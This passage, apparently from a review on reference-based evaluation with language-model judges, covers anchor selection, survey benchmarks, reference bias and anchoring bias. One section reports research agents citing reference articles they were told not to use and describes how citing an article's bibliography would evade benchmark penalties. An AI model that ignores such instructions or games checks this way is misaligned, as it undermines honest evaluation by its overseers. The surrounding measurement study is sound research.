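Rank correlation shows less benefit from references than accuracy does. Chen and colleagues report it for the research reports and the surveys, where Spearman's rho averaged 0.43 across the eight judges with the plain prompt and 0.39 with a reference. Among the stronger judges, Kimi-K2.6's correlation fell the most, from 0.53 to 0.35. The highest correlation, 0.62, came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the plain prompt.

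| What the judge grades | Plain prompt | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench reports | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| RealDeepResearch reports | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Survey structure | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Survey content | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The drop in the overall average comes entirely from survey content, and much of it from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, the two judges that ranked surveys backwards. Without those two, the average drops only from 0.52 to 0.51.

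These figures are still some evidence against the idea that a reference gives a judge a fixed point for comparing texts, since a fixed point should help the judge rank them better. The idea applies mainly to pointwise grading, where the judge's strictness can change between calls. The SurGE judge is given all four surveys at once and can compare them directly, so it has little need for a reference as a common standard. Pointwise grading gave mixed results, with a small rise on DeepResearch Bench and none on RealDeepResearch.

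Longer texts were harder to judge in some datasets but not in others. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges on each group. Accuracy tended to fall with length on RealDeepResearch, the surveys and the worked solutions. On DeepResearch Bench it peaked in the second-shortest group, and on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts. They ran this analysis with the plain prompt only, so it doesn't show whether a reference helps more on longer candidates.

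### Using a reference and a rubric together

In LongJudgeBench, judging with both a reference and a rubric reached 57.8% overall, slightly below the 58.4% for the reference alone. On the five document measures, the combination reached 53.7%, below the 55.5% for the rubric alone.

Combining the rubric with the reference hurt accuracy most on survey structure. The rubric alone raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 61.8%, and the reference alone raised it to 60.9%, but together they lowered it to 48.7%. Seven of the eight judges did worse with both than with only the reference. Qwen3-Max's accuracy dropped from 82.1% to 49.6%, and its rank correlation dropped from 0.71 to 0.19.

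Part of the loss may come from prompts that were too long. The four surveys on a topic together average about 115,000 tokens. Adding a reference as long as the human survey brings the total to about 138,000, before any instructions. A model with a 128,000-token limit could process the first prompt but not the second, for which it would return no verdict. Chen and colleagues found such overflows in a few combinations of judge, setting and dataset, especially where a prompt held candidates, a reference and a rubric. They counted each overflow as an error.

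The accuracy figures therefore depend on both whether a reference improves a judgment and whether the whole prompt fits in the judge's context window. Both matter to a developer using a particular model, but the figures may understate how much a reference helps a judge that can fit the whole prompt.

Overflow doesn't easily explain the drop on survey structure. A rubric is short next to a 23,000-token survey, so adding one to a prompt that already includes the reference should rarely push it over the limit. Qwen3-Max's drop in rank correlation also suggests that it ranked the surveys differently, although the published figures don't show how the correlations treated failed replies. Perhaps the rubric and the reference conflicted, for instance if the rubric rewarded a feature that the human survey lacked.

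With both aids, GPT-5.2 got only 15.4% of the structure pairs right, but its rank correlation was −0.05. If it had reversed the experts' order on the remaining pairs, the correlation would have been strongly negative, so most of its errors were probably ties or missing verdicts.

Developers can avoid most context-window overflows by having the judge read one candidate at a time. Together, a human reference and a survey of the longest type in SurGE come to about 70,000 tokens, roughly half the length of the listwise prompt.

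### The same surveys graded with and without a human survey

*LongJudgeBench* does not specify who wrote most of its references. In *SurveyBench*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) graded the same machine-written surveys with and without human-written surveys as references. *SurveyEval* does not include this comparison.

The test has 20 computer science topics, such as graph neural networks and hallucination in language models, each with a published survey. Four systems wrote surveys on the same topics. The judge scored each outline from 1 to 5 for coverage, relevance and structure, and each text on the same scale for coverage, depth, focus, coherence and fluency. In one setting the judge received only the survey it was grading. In the other it also received the human survey, to which Sun and colleagues assigned a score of 5, and rated how far the system's survey met the same standard.

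| Survey written by | Outline, no reference | Outline, human reference | Content, no reference | Content, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4.85 | 3.57 | 4.97 | 4.42 |
| AutoSurvey | 4.97 | 3.88 | 5.00 | 4.03 |
| SurveyForge | 5.00 | 4.01 | 5.00 | 4.03 |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | 4.99 | 4.37 | 5.00 | 4.20 |
| People | 4.93 | 5 (fixed) | 4.94 | 5 (fixed) |

Without a reference, the judge gave almost everything full marks. On content, the four systems scored within 0.03 points of one another, and all of them scored higher than the human surveys. The gap widened when the judge graded the surveys one chapter at a time, with an average of 4.67 for the human surveys and between 4.81 and 4.98 for the systems. Sun and colleagues call these scores inflated and think the judge was rewarding something other than quality.

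With the human survey in the prompt, the systems' scores spanned 0.39 points on content and 0.80 on outlines. Lower scores were to be expected because the instructions make the human survey the top of the scale, so even a better candidate can't score above it. The ranking of people over machines in this setting is therefore an assumption of the test.

The reference also changed how the systems ranked on content. OpenAI's agent had the lowest content score without a reference and the highest with one. On outlines, only the two best systems, SurveyForge and LLM×MapReduce-V2, traded places. A change in order means that the judge weighed the texts differently, whereas a wider spread could come from a judge using more of the scale.

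Sun and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so they can't show that the new order is better. Another part of their study offers a partial check. They had a language model answer questions from passages of a given survey, and a judge graded the answers. If a survey covers a subject only superficially, the model can't answer detailed questions from it. The general questions, which asked for things like definitions, classifications of methods and the history of the field, fell into seven categories. OpenAI's agent had the highest win rate in five categories, and LLM×MapReduce-V2 had the highest in the other two.

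Another set of questions came from passages in published surveys. On these, LLM×MapReduce-V2 scored 3.19 out of 10, OpenAI's agent 1.97, AutoSurvey 1.58 and SurveyForge 1.48. The two systems with the best content scores when graded against a human reference also scored highest on both sets of questions, whereas grading without a reference put OpenAI's agent last. This suggests that the reference improved the ranking, but the evidence is weak because a language model also graded the answers, and questions drawn from human surveys favour systems that cover the same topics as people do.

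Fixing every human survey at 5 is also a problem because the 20 surveys aren't equally good or equally recent. They appeared between December 2020 and September 2025. All four systems had higher content scores on the ten older topics than on the ten newer ones, with OpenAI's agent averaging 4.60 and 4.24 respectively. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the richer literature on established subjects. But a candidate written in 2025 can also draw on years of research published after a 2020 survey, so an older survey may be an easier standard to match.

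## Which document to use as the reference

A developer who grades surveys of leak detection may have several possible references: an engineer's excellent survey, a competent report from last year's best research agent, and a thin report from a small model. If the judge only names the better of two texts and every candidate loses to the engineer's survey, the developer can't tell from the verdicts which candidate is best.

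### How the anchor's level limits a comparison

Suppose candidate A is better than B, and B is better than C. All three lose to the engineer's survey, so no pair of candidates gets different verdicts. Against the competent report, A wins while B and C lose, so the verdicts differ for two of the three pairs, A–B and A–C. All three beat the thin report, so again no pair gets different verdicts. An anchor's informativeness is the share of pairs with different verdicts, averaged over all tasks.

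*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the anchor's level matters. The study used 22 language models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, which contains 500 difficult questions on subjects such as programming and mathematics and 250 creative writing tasks. Each model took a turn as the anchor, and a judge compared the other models' answers with the anchor's. Each of five judges also compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. A good anchor produces nearly the same ranking of the models as comparing every pair does.

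The table shows six of the anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column, calculated from Kendall's tau, shows how many of the 231 model pairs the anchor's ranking orders differently from the full ranking.

| Anchor | Informative comparisons (%) | Tau with the full ranking | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8 | 0.957 | 5 |
| o3 Mini | 61.1 | 0.948 | 6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 61.0 | 0.913 | 10 |
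| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.7 | 0.870 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9 | 0.827 | 20 |
| o3 | 45.5 | 0.818 | 21 |

Tau is highest for anchors that rank in the middle of the 22 models and falls toward either end. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst anchor, and the low-ranked Llama 4 Maverick was almost as bad. The mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B was the best. Informativeness accounts for only about 59% of the variation in tau. GPT-4.5 had almost the highest informativeness, but with it as the anchor, twice as many pairs came out in a different order as with Gemma.

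The finding that strong models make poor anchors is more reliable than the finding that weak ones do. o3 was the worst anchor with all five judges, whether the results were compared with the full ranking or with a ranking based on human votes from the website Chatbot Arena. Llama 4 Maverick did badly with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but reached a tau of 0.922 with GPT-OSS 120B. When the test was repeated with 11 models on the AlpacaEval prompts, the worst anchor was Falcon 40B, an early open model, with a tau of 0.600.

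Small differences between anchors may be noise, since six single anchors agreed with the human ranking better than DeepSeek-V3's full ranking did, which had a tau of 0.495. But the larger differences matter. Changing the anchor changed agreement with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while changing the judge changed it by 0.18.

### How many tasks a test needs

An uninformative anchor also makes a test more expensive. Suppose one of two systems wins 55% of the comparisons that separate them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs 617 informative comparisons. Dividing by the anchor's informativeness gives the number of prompts, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate:

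| Informative comparisons won by the better system | Informative comparisons needed | Prompts needed with o3 Mini as anchor | Prompts needed with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Even with the most informative anchor, separating two close systems takes more than the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard. Benchmarks of long documents are much smaller. DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks, enough to detect an advantage of roughly two wins to one. The 20 topics in SurveyBench would be too few to detect even a three-to-one advantage. These figures assume one verdict per task. A judge that scores many criteria for each document provides more information per task, although verdicts on the same document are not independent.

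Adding prompts doesn't make up for a bad anchor. Averaged over all the anchors, agreement with the human ranking reached that of the full comparisons at about 600 prompts. With o3 as the anchor, agreement stayed far below that of the full comparisons at every number of prompts tested, up to 750.

A developer can spot a bad anchor by testing it on a small sample. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated how informative each anchor was from ten random prompts and at least eight models, the estimates had a correlation above 0.91 with the full results. The strongest and weakest models were consistently among the least informative anchors. For a leak detection benchmark, a developer would grade a few systems on ten topics against each possible reference before choosing one.

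### How far this applies to long documents

All the anchors in this study were model outputs, mostly in reply to short prompts. Few Arena-Hard answers require the document-level checks that Chen and colleagues describe. The judge compared each answer with the anchor, but the prompt did not present the anchor as a standard or tell the judge to learn facts from it. The results therefore apply to a reference used as a fixed point of comparison and don't measure its value as an answer key or an example of good work.

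The problem is worst when the judge can only declare a win or loss. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. With only wins and losses, those prompts would not help rank the other models, and at most about 17% of o3's comparisons could be informative. The actual figure was 45% because the judge could also distinguish a slight loss from a clear one. Using these degrees in the statistical test reduced the number of prompts needed with an average anchor from 1,143 to 930.

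Numerical scores preserve even more information. RACE divides a candidate's total by the sum of its own total and the reference's, so raising a candidate from 8 to 9 adds 2.9 points when the reference scores 8 and 2.6 points when it scores 4. The formula is therefore not very sensitive to the reference's level, but it can't separate the candidates if the judge gives them all a 9 because they are all clearly better than the reference. In SurveyBench, scores spread out when the judge was given a human survey fixed at the top of the scale, so a strong reference didn't prevent that judge from separating the systems.

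An expert document can also be close to the candidates in quality. The Wikipedia articles that Wang and colleagues used were close to the level of the best research agents' reports. If the two best agents won criteria independently of each other, the grader would give them different verdicts on about 49% of criteria, which is close to the maximum for win-or-lose grading. For the two weakest agents, the figure would be only about 17%.

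The articles were also much harder to beat in some subjects than in others, even though all of them had passed the same Wikipedia review. Averaged over all the agents, candidates won less than 20% of criteria in history and mathematics but more than 40% in natural sciences and in philosophy and religion. A benchmark that picks its references by reputation may therefore distinguish well between systems on some topics and hardly at all on others.

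### Why an expert document may still be the better choice

A mid-level report is useful for ranking systems, but beating it has little meaning outside the benchmark. If a system's survey of leak detection is as good as a hydraulic engineer's, a water company has a reason to use it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise developers to use a natural baseline when they have one, but not to infer from it how other systems compare with each other. Expert work is the natural baseline for testing whether a system can match an expert, but ranking the systems may need a different anchor.

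An expert document is also independent of the systems being tested, whereas the references in RACE come from one of them. *AgentDisCo* (2026), which introduces a research agent of the same name, released a set of new research questions with the agent's own reports as references. Other developers who use these questions will be comparing their systems' reports with a competitor's. If AgentDisCo missed an important source, the reference lacks it too, and the judge may not notice when a candidate makes the same omission.

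The reference's level also matters less when the judge uses it to check facts, because accuracy is then more important than how hard the reference is to beat. A mediocre report on pipes might be ideal for comparison but contain several mistakes about plastic. A developer could give the judge a checklist drawn from the engineer's survey to check facts, and the mediocre report to compare new reports against. None of the studies above tested this combination.

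A weaker reference can still be better than none, at least for training. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* repeated its training experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini instead of the stronger DeepSeek-V3. The small model trained with these references scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 42.6 and 41.7 when it judged its answers without references. With DeepSeek-V3's references, the AlpacaEval score was far higher, but most of that gap arose before the judging, when the model learned to imitate the references. All of these references were machine-written and short.

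### When candidates overtake the reference

A fixed reference may become easy to beat within a year. In the original test of RACE, both Google's and OpenAI's agents scored below 50, the score for matching the April 2025 reference reports. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* lists 14 systems from the official leaderboard as of 14 September 2026. Ten of them scored above 50, and the best scored 55.99.

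A language model with only a web search tool can now beat these references, without a specialised research agent. Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 this way in *Don't Stop Early*, and it scored 51.51. Their own agent, built on the same model, scored 53.40. AgentDisCo scored 51.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.02 with Claude Opus 4.6. These scores don't form a single ranking, because Choubey and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge while the leaderboard used GPT-5.5.

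A score of 55.99 means the candidate's total is about 27% higher than the reference's, so the reference must typically get less than about 7.9 out of 10. The score doesn't show how the candidate compares with an expert, because no expert wrote the reference. It could mean that the candidate is excellent or that the April 2025 report was mediocre.

LongCat's agent scored 55 overall, which hides how much its lead over the reference varied by quality. It scored 56.21 for comprehensiveness and 56.48 for insight, but 49.96 for readability. The judge found much more in its reports than in the reference reports from 2025, but didn't find them any easier to read.

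People have also checked the method less thoroughly at high scores. When Du and colleagues compared RACE with expert ratings in 2025, they used reports from agents whose average scores were below 50. Experts may agree with the judge less often when two reports are both clearly better than the reference, because the judge might reward extra material that a reader wouldn't want or miss improvements that the reference doesn't help it detect.

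Win-or-lose grading makes this problem worse, because an anchor can't separate the candidates if it beats all of them or loses to all of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep recalibrating the anchor to the systems they want to rank. But scores against a new reference can't be compared with scores against the old one. If a developer replaces the 2025 reports with stronger ones, every system's score will fall even though its quality hasn't changed. Grading a few systems against both sets of reports would show how large the shift is.

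### References that age or contain errors

Published surveys go out of date even if no system writes better ones. A judge that uses a 2015 survey as its reference may treat a candidate's correct description of a 2024 sensor as unsupported.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives evidence that judges make this kind of mistake when grading news summaries. Judges that had a human-written reference summary but not the news article were no better at finding errors than judges with neither (balanced accuracy of 0.552 and 0.565). They reported correct sentences as unsupported when the reference did not cover them. When the judge had both the reference and the article, it raised false alarms in 70% of error-free cases, compared with 31% when it had only the article. It seemed to rely mainly on the reference. If judges of long documents behave the same way, giving them recent papers beside an old survey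 may not prevent the mistake.

Wang and colleagues reduced the effect of the reference's age by saving the Wikipedia articles on 15 December 2025 and collecting the agents' articles between that day and 19 December. The human and machine writers therefore had access to nearly the same information. This is true for only one round of testing, because an agent that writes on the same subjects in late 2026 has another year of sources, so the team plans to keep adding new articles. RACE's reference reports were 17 months old at the September 2026 test, so on a question about a current market, some of a candidate's advantage may come from newer data.

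The instructions can also allow for an incomplete reference. The judges in *GPBam* must credit legally sound departures from the reference solution. A judge grading a survey could likewise accept claims that the reference lacks if reliable sources support them. This works only if the judge knows the subject or can check the sources.

Errors in the reference are harder to allow for because nothing indicates to the judge that they are there. Many of the machine-written references in MT-Bench were wrong, and expert documents contain mistakes too. Wang and colleagues counted an agent's statements as false when they contradicted the facts in the Wikipedia article. The rate of such statements ranged from 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro's agent to 24.7% for LangChain's agent with GPT-4.1.

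Some of the conflicts with Wikipedia may instead arise because Wikipedia is wrong or its sources disagree. Only 2.9% of the statements by the agent with GPT-4.1 contradicted the pages it cited, so many of its conflicts with Wikipedia may come from differences between sources. An expert could check a sample of the conflicts to estimate how often the reference is wrong, which would take much less work than checking every fact in 100 articles.

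### Systems that find the reference

A system that searches the web may find the published document that the judge will later use as the reference. SurveyEval makes this particularly easy because it gives each system the title of the human survey as its task. The system can then score well by copying the expert's structure and conclusions, so the comparison measures how well it copies.

Most benchmark builders forbid systems in the prompt from using the reference document, but the systems don't always comply. In the Wikipedia comparison, Perplexity's agent cited the forbidden article for 34% of its statements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent for 15%. The rate was below 1% for OpenAI's agent and zero for the Grok and Doubao agents. Wang and colleagues left these statements out of their fact count but don't describe a similar correction for writing quality.

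DeepResearch Bench II takes its checklists from expert articles. If a candidate meets a checklist item with a sentence that cites the blocked source article, it scores −1 for that item instead of getting credit. Both this penalty and the Wikipedia filter depend on honest citations. An agent that read the expert's article but cited the papers in the article's bibliography instead would escape both.

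Sun and colleagues told OpenAI's agent not to use existing surveys. They considered the three other systems safe because those systems could read only the titles and abstracts of retrieved papers. But they also say that one of the three, SurveyForge, uses outlines from existing surveys to help plan its own. Part of its outline score may therefore come from human surveys on the same subject.

A ban on searching doesn't help if the document was in the model's training data. One reference in SurveyBench is a survey of language model evaluation that has been cited more than 4,000 times, and it was probably in the training data of many newer models. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing articles that first appeared after the training data of most current models ended. This leaves them with only a few hundred suitable articles, and each new generation of models is more likely to have been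 trained on them.

Blocking the reference can also make a task unfair if the necessary facts appear nowhere else. The LongCat team faced this problem when they built training tasks from published review articles. For each factual requirement, they searched the web, discarded any copy of the original article, and checked whether the other pages supported the whole requirement. They kept a task only if all of its remaining requirements passed. A benchmark builder could test a checklist from an expert's survey in the same way.

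All these bans make the test less realistic. Someone who asks for an overview of leak detection would want the system to read the best existing survey, as a human author would do.

### Several references, or none

Using several reference documents makes the result depend less on any one of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by starting with one random anchor and adding others until all 22 models were in use, and they repeated this in 40 different orders. Tau between the anchor-based ranking and the full ranking averaged 0.92 for one anchor, then rose and became more stable as they added more. It had to reach 1.0 at the end, because using all 22 anchors is the same as comparing every pair.

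Adding more anchors to a randomly chosen one could therefore improve the result by at most 0.08, while starting with a random model instead of o3 improved it by 0.10. A developer whose only reference is too strong may gain more by replacing it than by adding a second one.

A second expert document might help mainly by covering topics the first omits. For example, one survey of leak detection may omit satellites while another includes them, so a judge with both would be less likely to treat a sound section on satellites as unsupported. The Arena-Hard experiment can't show this because it used its anchors only as opponents. A second survey also adds perhaps 20,000 tokens to a prompt that may already be near the judge's limit. Grading the candidate against each survey separately avoids the longer prompt, but then each judge can't use one survey to fill gaps in the other. It is still unknown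 whether several expert references improve the grading of long documents.

The judges in *GPBam* also grade control answers, such as the solution to a different case, which mark other points on the scale. If that solution scored nearly as high as a real answer, the judges would be rewarding legal style. A survey benchmark could run the same check by including an expert survey on an unrelated topic, such as bridge inspection, among the candidates.

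Developers can also do without a reference. To rank two or three systems, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair, because three systems make three pairs, the same number of comparisons as grading each against an outside anchor. Wu and colleagues compare every pair for nine research agents on 40 tasks. Their judge rates each pair on five levels, from clearly worse to clearly better, and these ratings give each report an expected score against the other eight. This design avoids the risk that candidates will surpass the reference, or that the reference will become outdated or leak.

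When every report is compared with every other, the number of comparisons rises quickly with the number of systems. Nine reports make 36 pairs per task, or 72 comparisons when the judge reads each pair in both orders, whereas grading against one reference in both orders takes 18. The scores also depend on which systems take part. If a stronger tenth system joins, the expected scores of the other nine will fall even though their reports haven't changed.

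## How a reference pulls ratings toward texts that resemble it

A task like the leak detection survey has many good answers. The engineer groups the methods by pipe material. Another expert might group them by cost, spend half the pages on large mains, and write a survey two-thirds as long. A judge given only the engineer's survey may treat the engineer's choices as requirements and give the other expert a lower score. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

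### How a correct addition can cost points

Suppose the engineer covers ten subtopics. Candidate A covers eight of them. Candidate B covers the same eight equally well and adds a sound section on finding leaks by satellite, so B is the more useful survey.

If the judge counts only how many of the engineer's subtopics each candidate covers, both get 8 out of 10 and B earns nothing for the extra section. If it also checks how much of each candidate appears in the engineer's survey, B does worse, because only eight of its nine subtopics are there, compared with all eight of A's. Combining the two measures into an F1 score, as the checklist method CLEAR does, gives A 0.89 and B 0.84.

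If the reference is replaced with a second expert's survey, which covers the same eight subtopics plus satellites and one other, A still gets 0.89 but B rises to 0.95. The ranking reverses even though neither candidate has changed.

A length limit makes the problem worse. If B has to drop one of the eight shared subtopics to make room for satellites, its score against the engineer's survey falls to 0.78. A judge that gives an overall impression doesn't calculate these numbers, but it can make the same mistake if it treats every difference from the reference as a fault.

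### When the reference is unlike the responses

In *RevisEval* (2024, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a reference helps less when it differs from the responses. They had GPT-4 grade MT-Bench chat answers, using GPT-4's own answers as references. They grouped the cases by how similar the responses were to the reference, as measured by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning. GPT-4's agreement with people rose with similarity when it had the reference, and stayed about level when it didn't.

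That result may be weak evidence about judges. In the graph's caption, the preferred response is the one with the higher BERTScore, so the rising line may only show when a similarity measure works well. A second comparison clearly uses GPT-4 as the judge. The last column below shows GPT-4's agreement with human ratings when it had a reference, divided by its agreement when it had none, so a value below 1 means the reference lowered agreement.

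| Task | Author of the reference | Similarity to the responses | Agreement with reference ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | People | 65.1 | 1.20 |
| Text from structured data | People | 59.1 | 0.98 |
| MT-Bench chat answers | GPT-4 | 25.0 | 1.00 |
| News summaries | People | 23.5 | 1.02 |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | GPT-4 | 13.0 | 0.95 |
| Story endings | People | 12.9 | 0.74 |

The trend depends mostly on translation and story endings. In the other four tasks, the reference changed agreement by 5% or less, and in the structured-data task it slightly lowered agreement even though the responses were very similar to the reference. Besides similarity, the tasks also differ in how much freedom the writer has, since a translator has to follow the source while a story can end in many ways.

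In the story result, the human-written reference still clearly made grading worse. Kendall's tau between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings fell from 0.24 to 0.18 when the prompt included a human-written ending. It fell from 0.26 to 0.09 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the team had trained as a judge. These endings are only a few sentences long. A survey has more facts that a reference can help check, but its author also has more choices to make.

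One of the team's examples shows how a judge can treat a reference's answer as a requirement. The task was to put "happy" and "joyful" in the correct word group. One response was "Emotions", and the other was "Happy -> Emotions", which left out "joyful". The reference, written by GPT-4, classed the two words as synonyms. The judge criticised both responses for omitting "synonyms" and chose the incomplete one. It had chosen the same response without a reference, so the reference changed its reasoning but not its verdict.

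Which of an author's texts serves as the reference can also matter. *SeenRef* (2026) tested models trained to imitate particular authors. Judges saw a text by one author and chose between a model trained on that author and a model trained on another. They picked the model trained on that author in 75.4% of judgments when the reference was one of its training texts, and in 63.4% when it was not. Rewarding a similar style was appropriate in this test, but using a training text made the imitation look more successful. A survey system trained on the engineer's article could gain an advantage in the same way.

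In other tests, a reference reduced the effect of style on judges' decisions. *RM-Bench* includes pairs in which the worse answer is more elaborate than the better one. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that the small judge Kev-4B lost 26 points of accuracy on such pairs, but the loss disappeared when it had a reference. The judge then only had to check whether the final answer matched. A survey has no final answer to match, so the judge must decide which similarities matter.

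### Answers that say more or less than the reference

A judge can also mark down an answer for being more detailed than the reference. In *Beyond Case Law*, a test of questions about Korean fire-safety statutes, someone asked whether any parts of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The short official answer said the ramp might fall under an exemption for places such as barns, where moving air keeps detectors from working, and advised the person to consult the local fire station.

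GPT-4o's answer listed eight kinds of exempt location from the technical standard, including the one in the official answer. People marked it correct, but the judge, also GPT-4o, marked it wrong. The paper attributes most wrongful rejections to cases like this, where the official answer is terse and the model's is more specific.

The judge returned only a 1 or a 0, so this explanation is a guess. The judge had instructions to check whether the answer was correct and comprehensive enough compared with the official one, but none to penalise extra detail. It may instead have rejected the answer because the answer never advised consulting the fire station, or because most of the eight exemptions have little to do with a ramp. The judge also seems to have rejected answers that were less specific than the official ones, so it may treat the official level of detail as the right one, which would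 produce both errors.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which the reference has more detail than the question needs. One answer correctly says that the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution was ratified on December 6, 1865, but the reference also covers the amendment's passage. The answer is incomplete under strict labeling, but Zhang considered it correct. Zhang disagreed with the strict labels on nine of 60 sampled short answers, and all nine disagreements were of this kind.

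Zhang also had judges break each reference into claims and check whether the answer covered every one. The judges accepted 16% to 38% of the full answers written by two Claude models and rejected most of the others as incomplete. Nobody had verified that these answers were complete, so some of the rejections may have been right. With a 9,000-word survey as the reference, this method would find omissions in almost any candidate, because no two experts include all the same claims.

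Some prompts, such as RefEval's, explicitly discourage additions, and one of Zhang's rubrics lists "unsupported detail" among the things to consider. Such a rule suits questions with a short, definite answer, such as the dose of a drug. It is also reasonable when the user has set a length limit, or when the judge can check claims only against the reference and accepting an unsupported claim would be risky.

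The rule for a survey should depend on the task and the evidence. The satellite section belongs in a survey of leak detection if the section answers the user's request and reliable sources support it, whether or not the engineer mentions satellites. A section on the history of satellite launches would be padding even if the engineer had included one.

### A reference rewritten to fit the response

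To address this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues make a new reference from the response itself. A language model revises the response to correct its faults, or returns it unchanged if it is already good. The judge then grades the original response using the revised one as the reference. The revision keeps the response's valid choices, so most of the remaining differences between the two should be faults in the original.

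For pairwise grading, the method picks one of the two responses at random and revises it, using the other as a guide. The judge then compares both responses with the revised text. The table shows GPT-4's pairwise agreement with human preferences on three sets of short answers, all with machine-written references.

| Test set | No reference (%) | GPT-4's own answer (%) | Revised response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
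| MT-Bench | 81.2 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| LLMBar | 72.6 | 79.9 | 79.0 |

The revised response did best on the two sets with more open-ended tasks. On LLMBar, which tests precise instruction-following, GPT-4's own answer worked slightly better, probably because these tasks often have one right answer. On story endings, using a human-written ending as the reference lowered GPT-4's tau from 0.24 with no reference to 0.18. With a revised response, tau was 0.25, only slightly higher than with no reference.

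The extra model call this method needs doesn't explain its gains. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair three times without a reference and took the majority verdict, agreement was 81.2%, 71.9% and 74.9% on the three sets, lower in each case than with the revised response.

The method still depends on what the revising model knows. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct answer 68.6% of the time without a reference and 69.2% with a revised response as the reference. Using its own answer as the reference lowered accuracy to 55.8%. Revision avoided that drop but could add little knowledge, because a model that can't solve a problem often can't correct a solution to it.

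A reference that changes with the candidate also can't serve as a fixed point for comparing candidates. Suppose each survey is graded against its revised version. Survey A deserves 8 and its revision 9, while survey B deserves 5 and its revision 6. Each survey is one point below its reference, so subtracting the reference's score makes them equal. RACE's formula gives them 47.1 and 45.5. Against the engineer's survey, fixed at 8, they would get 50.0 and 38.5. In RACE the judge may change the reference's score from one call to the next, but when the reference is a revision of the candidate, its text changes as well.

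Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in pointwise grading by asking for an ordinary rating from 1 to 5. GPT-4's tau, averaged over four kinds of task, was 0.34 with revised responses and 0.32 with human-written references. So scores can still be comparable across candidates when each has its own reference, but the judge has to supply the common scale, because the revised text only helps it find faults.

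In pairwise grading, both responses are compared with the same reference, but that reference may still favour one of them. The team also tried having the model revise one response to make the reference, without seeing the other response. They report, without giving figures, that the resulting reference was very unlike the other response and favoured the one it came from. Choosing at random which response to revise keeps this bias from consistently helping one system, but the bias can still affect an individual verdict.

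Nobody has shown that the method works on long documents. A model revising a 9,000-word survey may improve the prose but still leave out the same subtopics, and the judge would have no sign that anything was missing. Giving the revising model the engineer's survey might help it fill the gaps, but the team didn't test this.

### Anchoring bias from earlier scores

A judge can favour texts that resemble the reference even if the prompt contains no numbers. Anchoring bias, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, does depend on a number. In their best-known experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The estimates were 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

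Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether a previous score affects a judge in a similar way. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all machine-written and of moderate to good quality. The team used three kinds of prompt:

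- The first contained the task, the text and the rubric.
- The second also said that the text was a revision.
- The third added an attempt number and a previous score, which a program had picked at random between 0 and 3.99.

The previous score carried no information about the text, but the prompt presented it as genuine. Across about 185,000 valid verdicts, seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the third prompt than with the first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41, DeepSeek-R1's by 0.27 and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.03. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. The largest effect relative to the spread of the scores was 0.71 standard deviations, for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

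These shifts mattered most near the pass mark. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

People could see that the wheel of fortune was irrelevant, but a judge told that an earlier grader gave a text 2 out of 5 has some reason to look at it more critically. The experiment also differed from the wheel in using only previous scores below the pass mark, so it can't show whether a high score would raise the verdict. The third prompt added an attempt number as well, so the previous score may not have caused the whole drop.

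In two closer tests, the size of the previous score affected GPT-4.1's rating of one text but not the other. GPT-4.1 usually gave a piece of creative writing a 5 when it was shown no previous score and shifted to 4 when it was shown one, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Its score for a summary about relativity rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the relativity summary to test two remedies. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. In the other, they warned it to ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision history.

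| Instruction | Score without earlier results | Score with earlier results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
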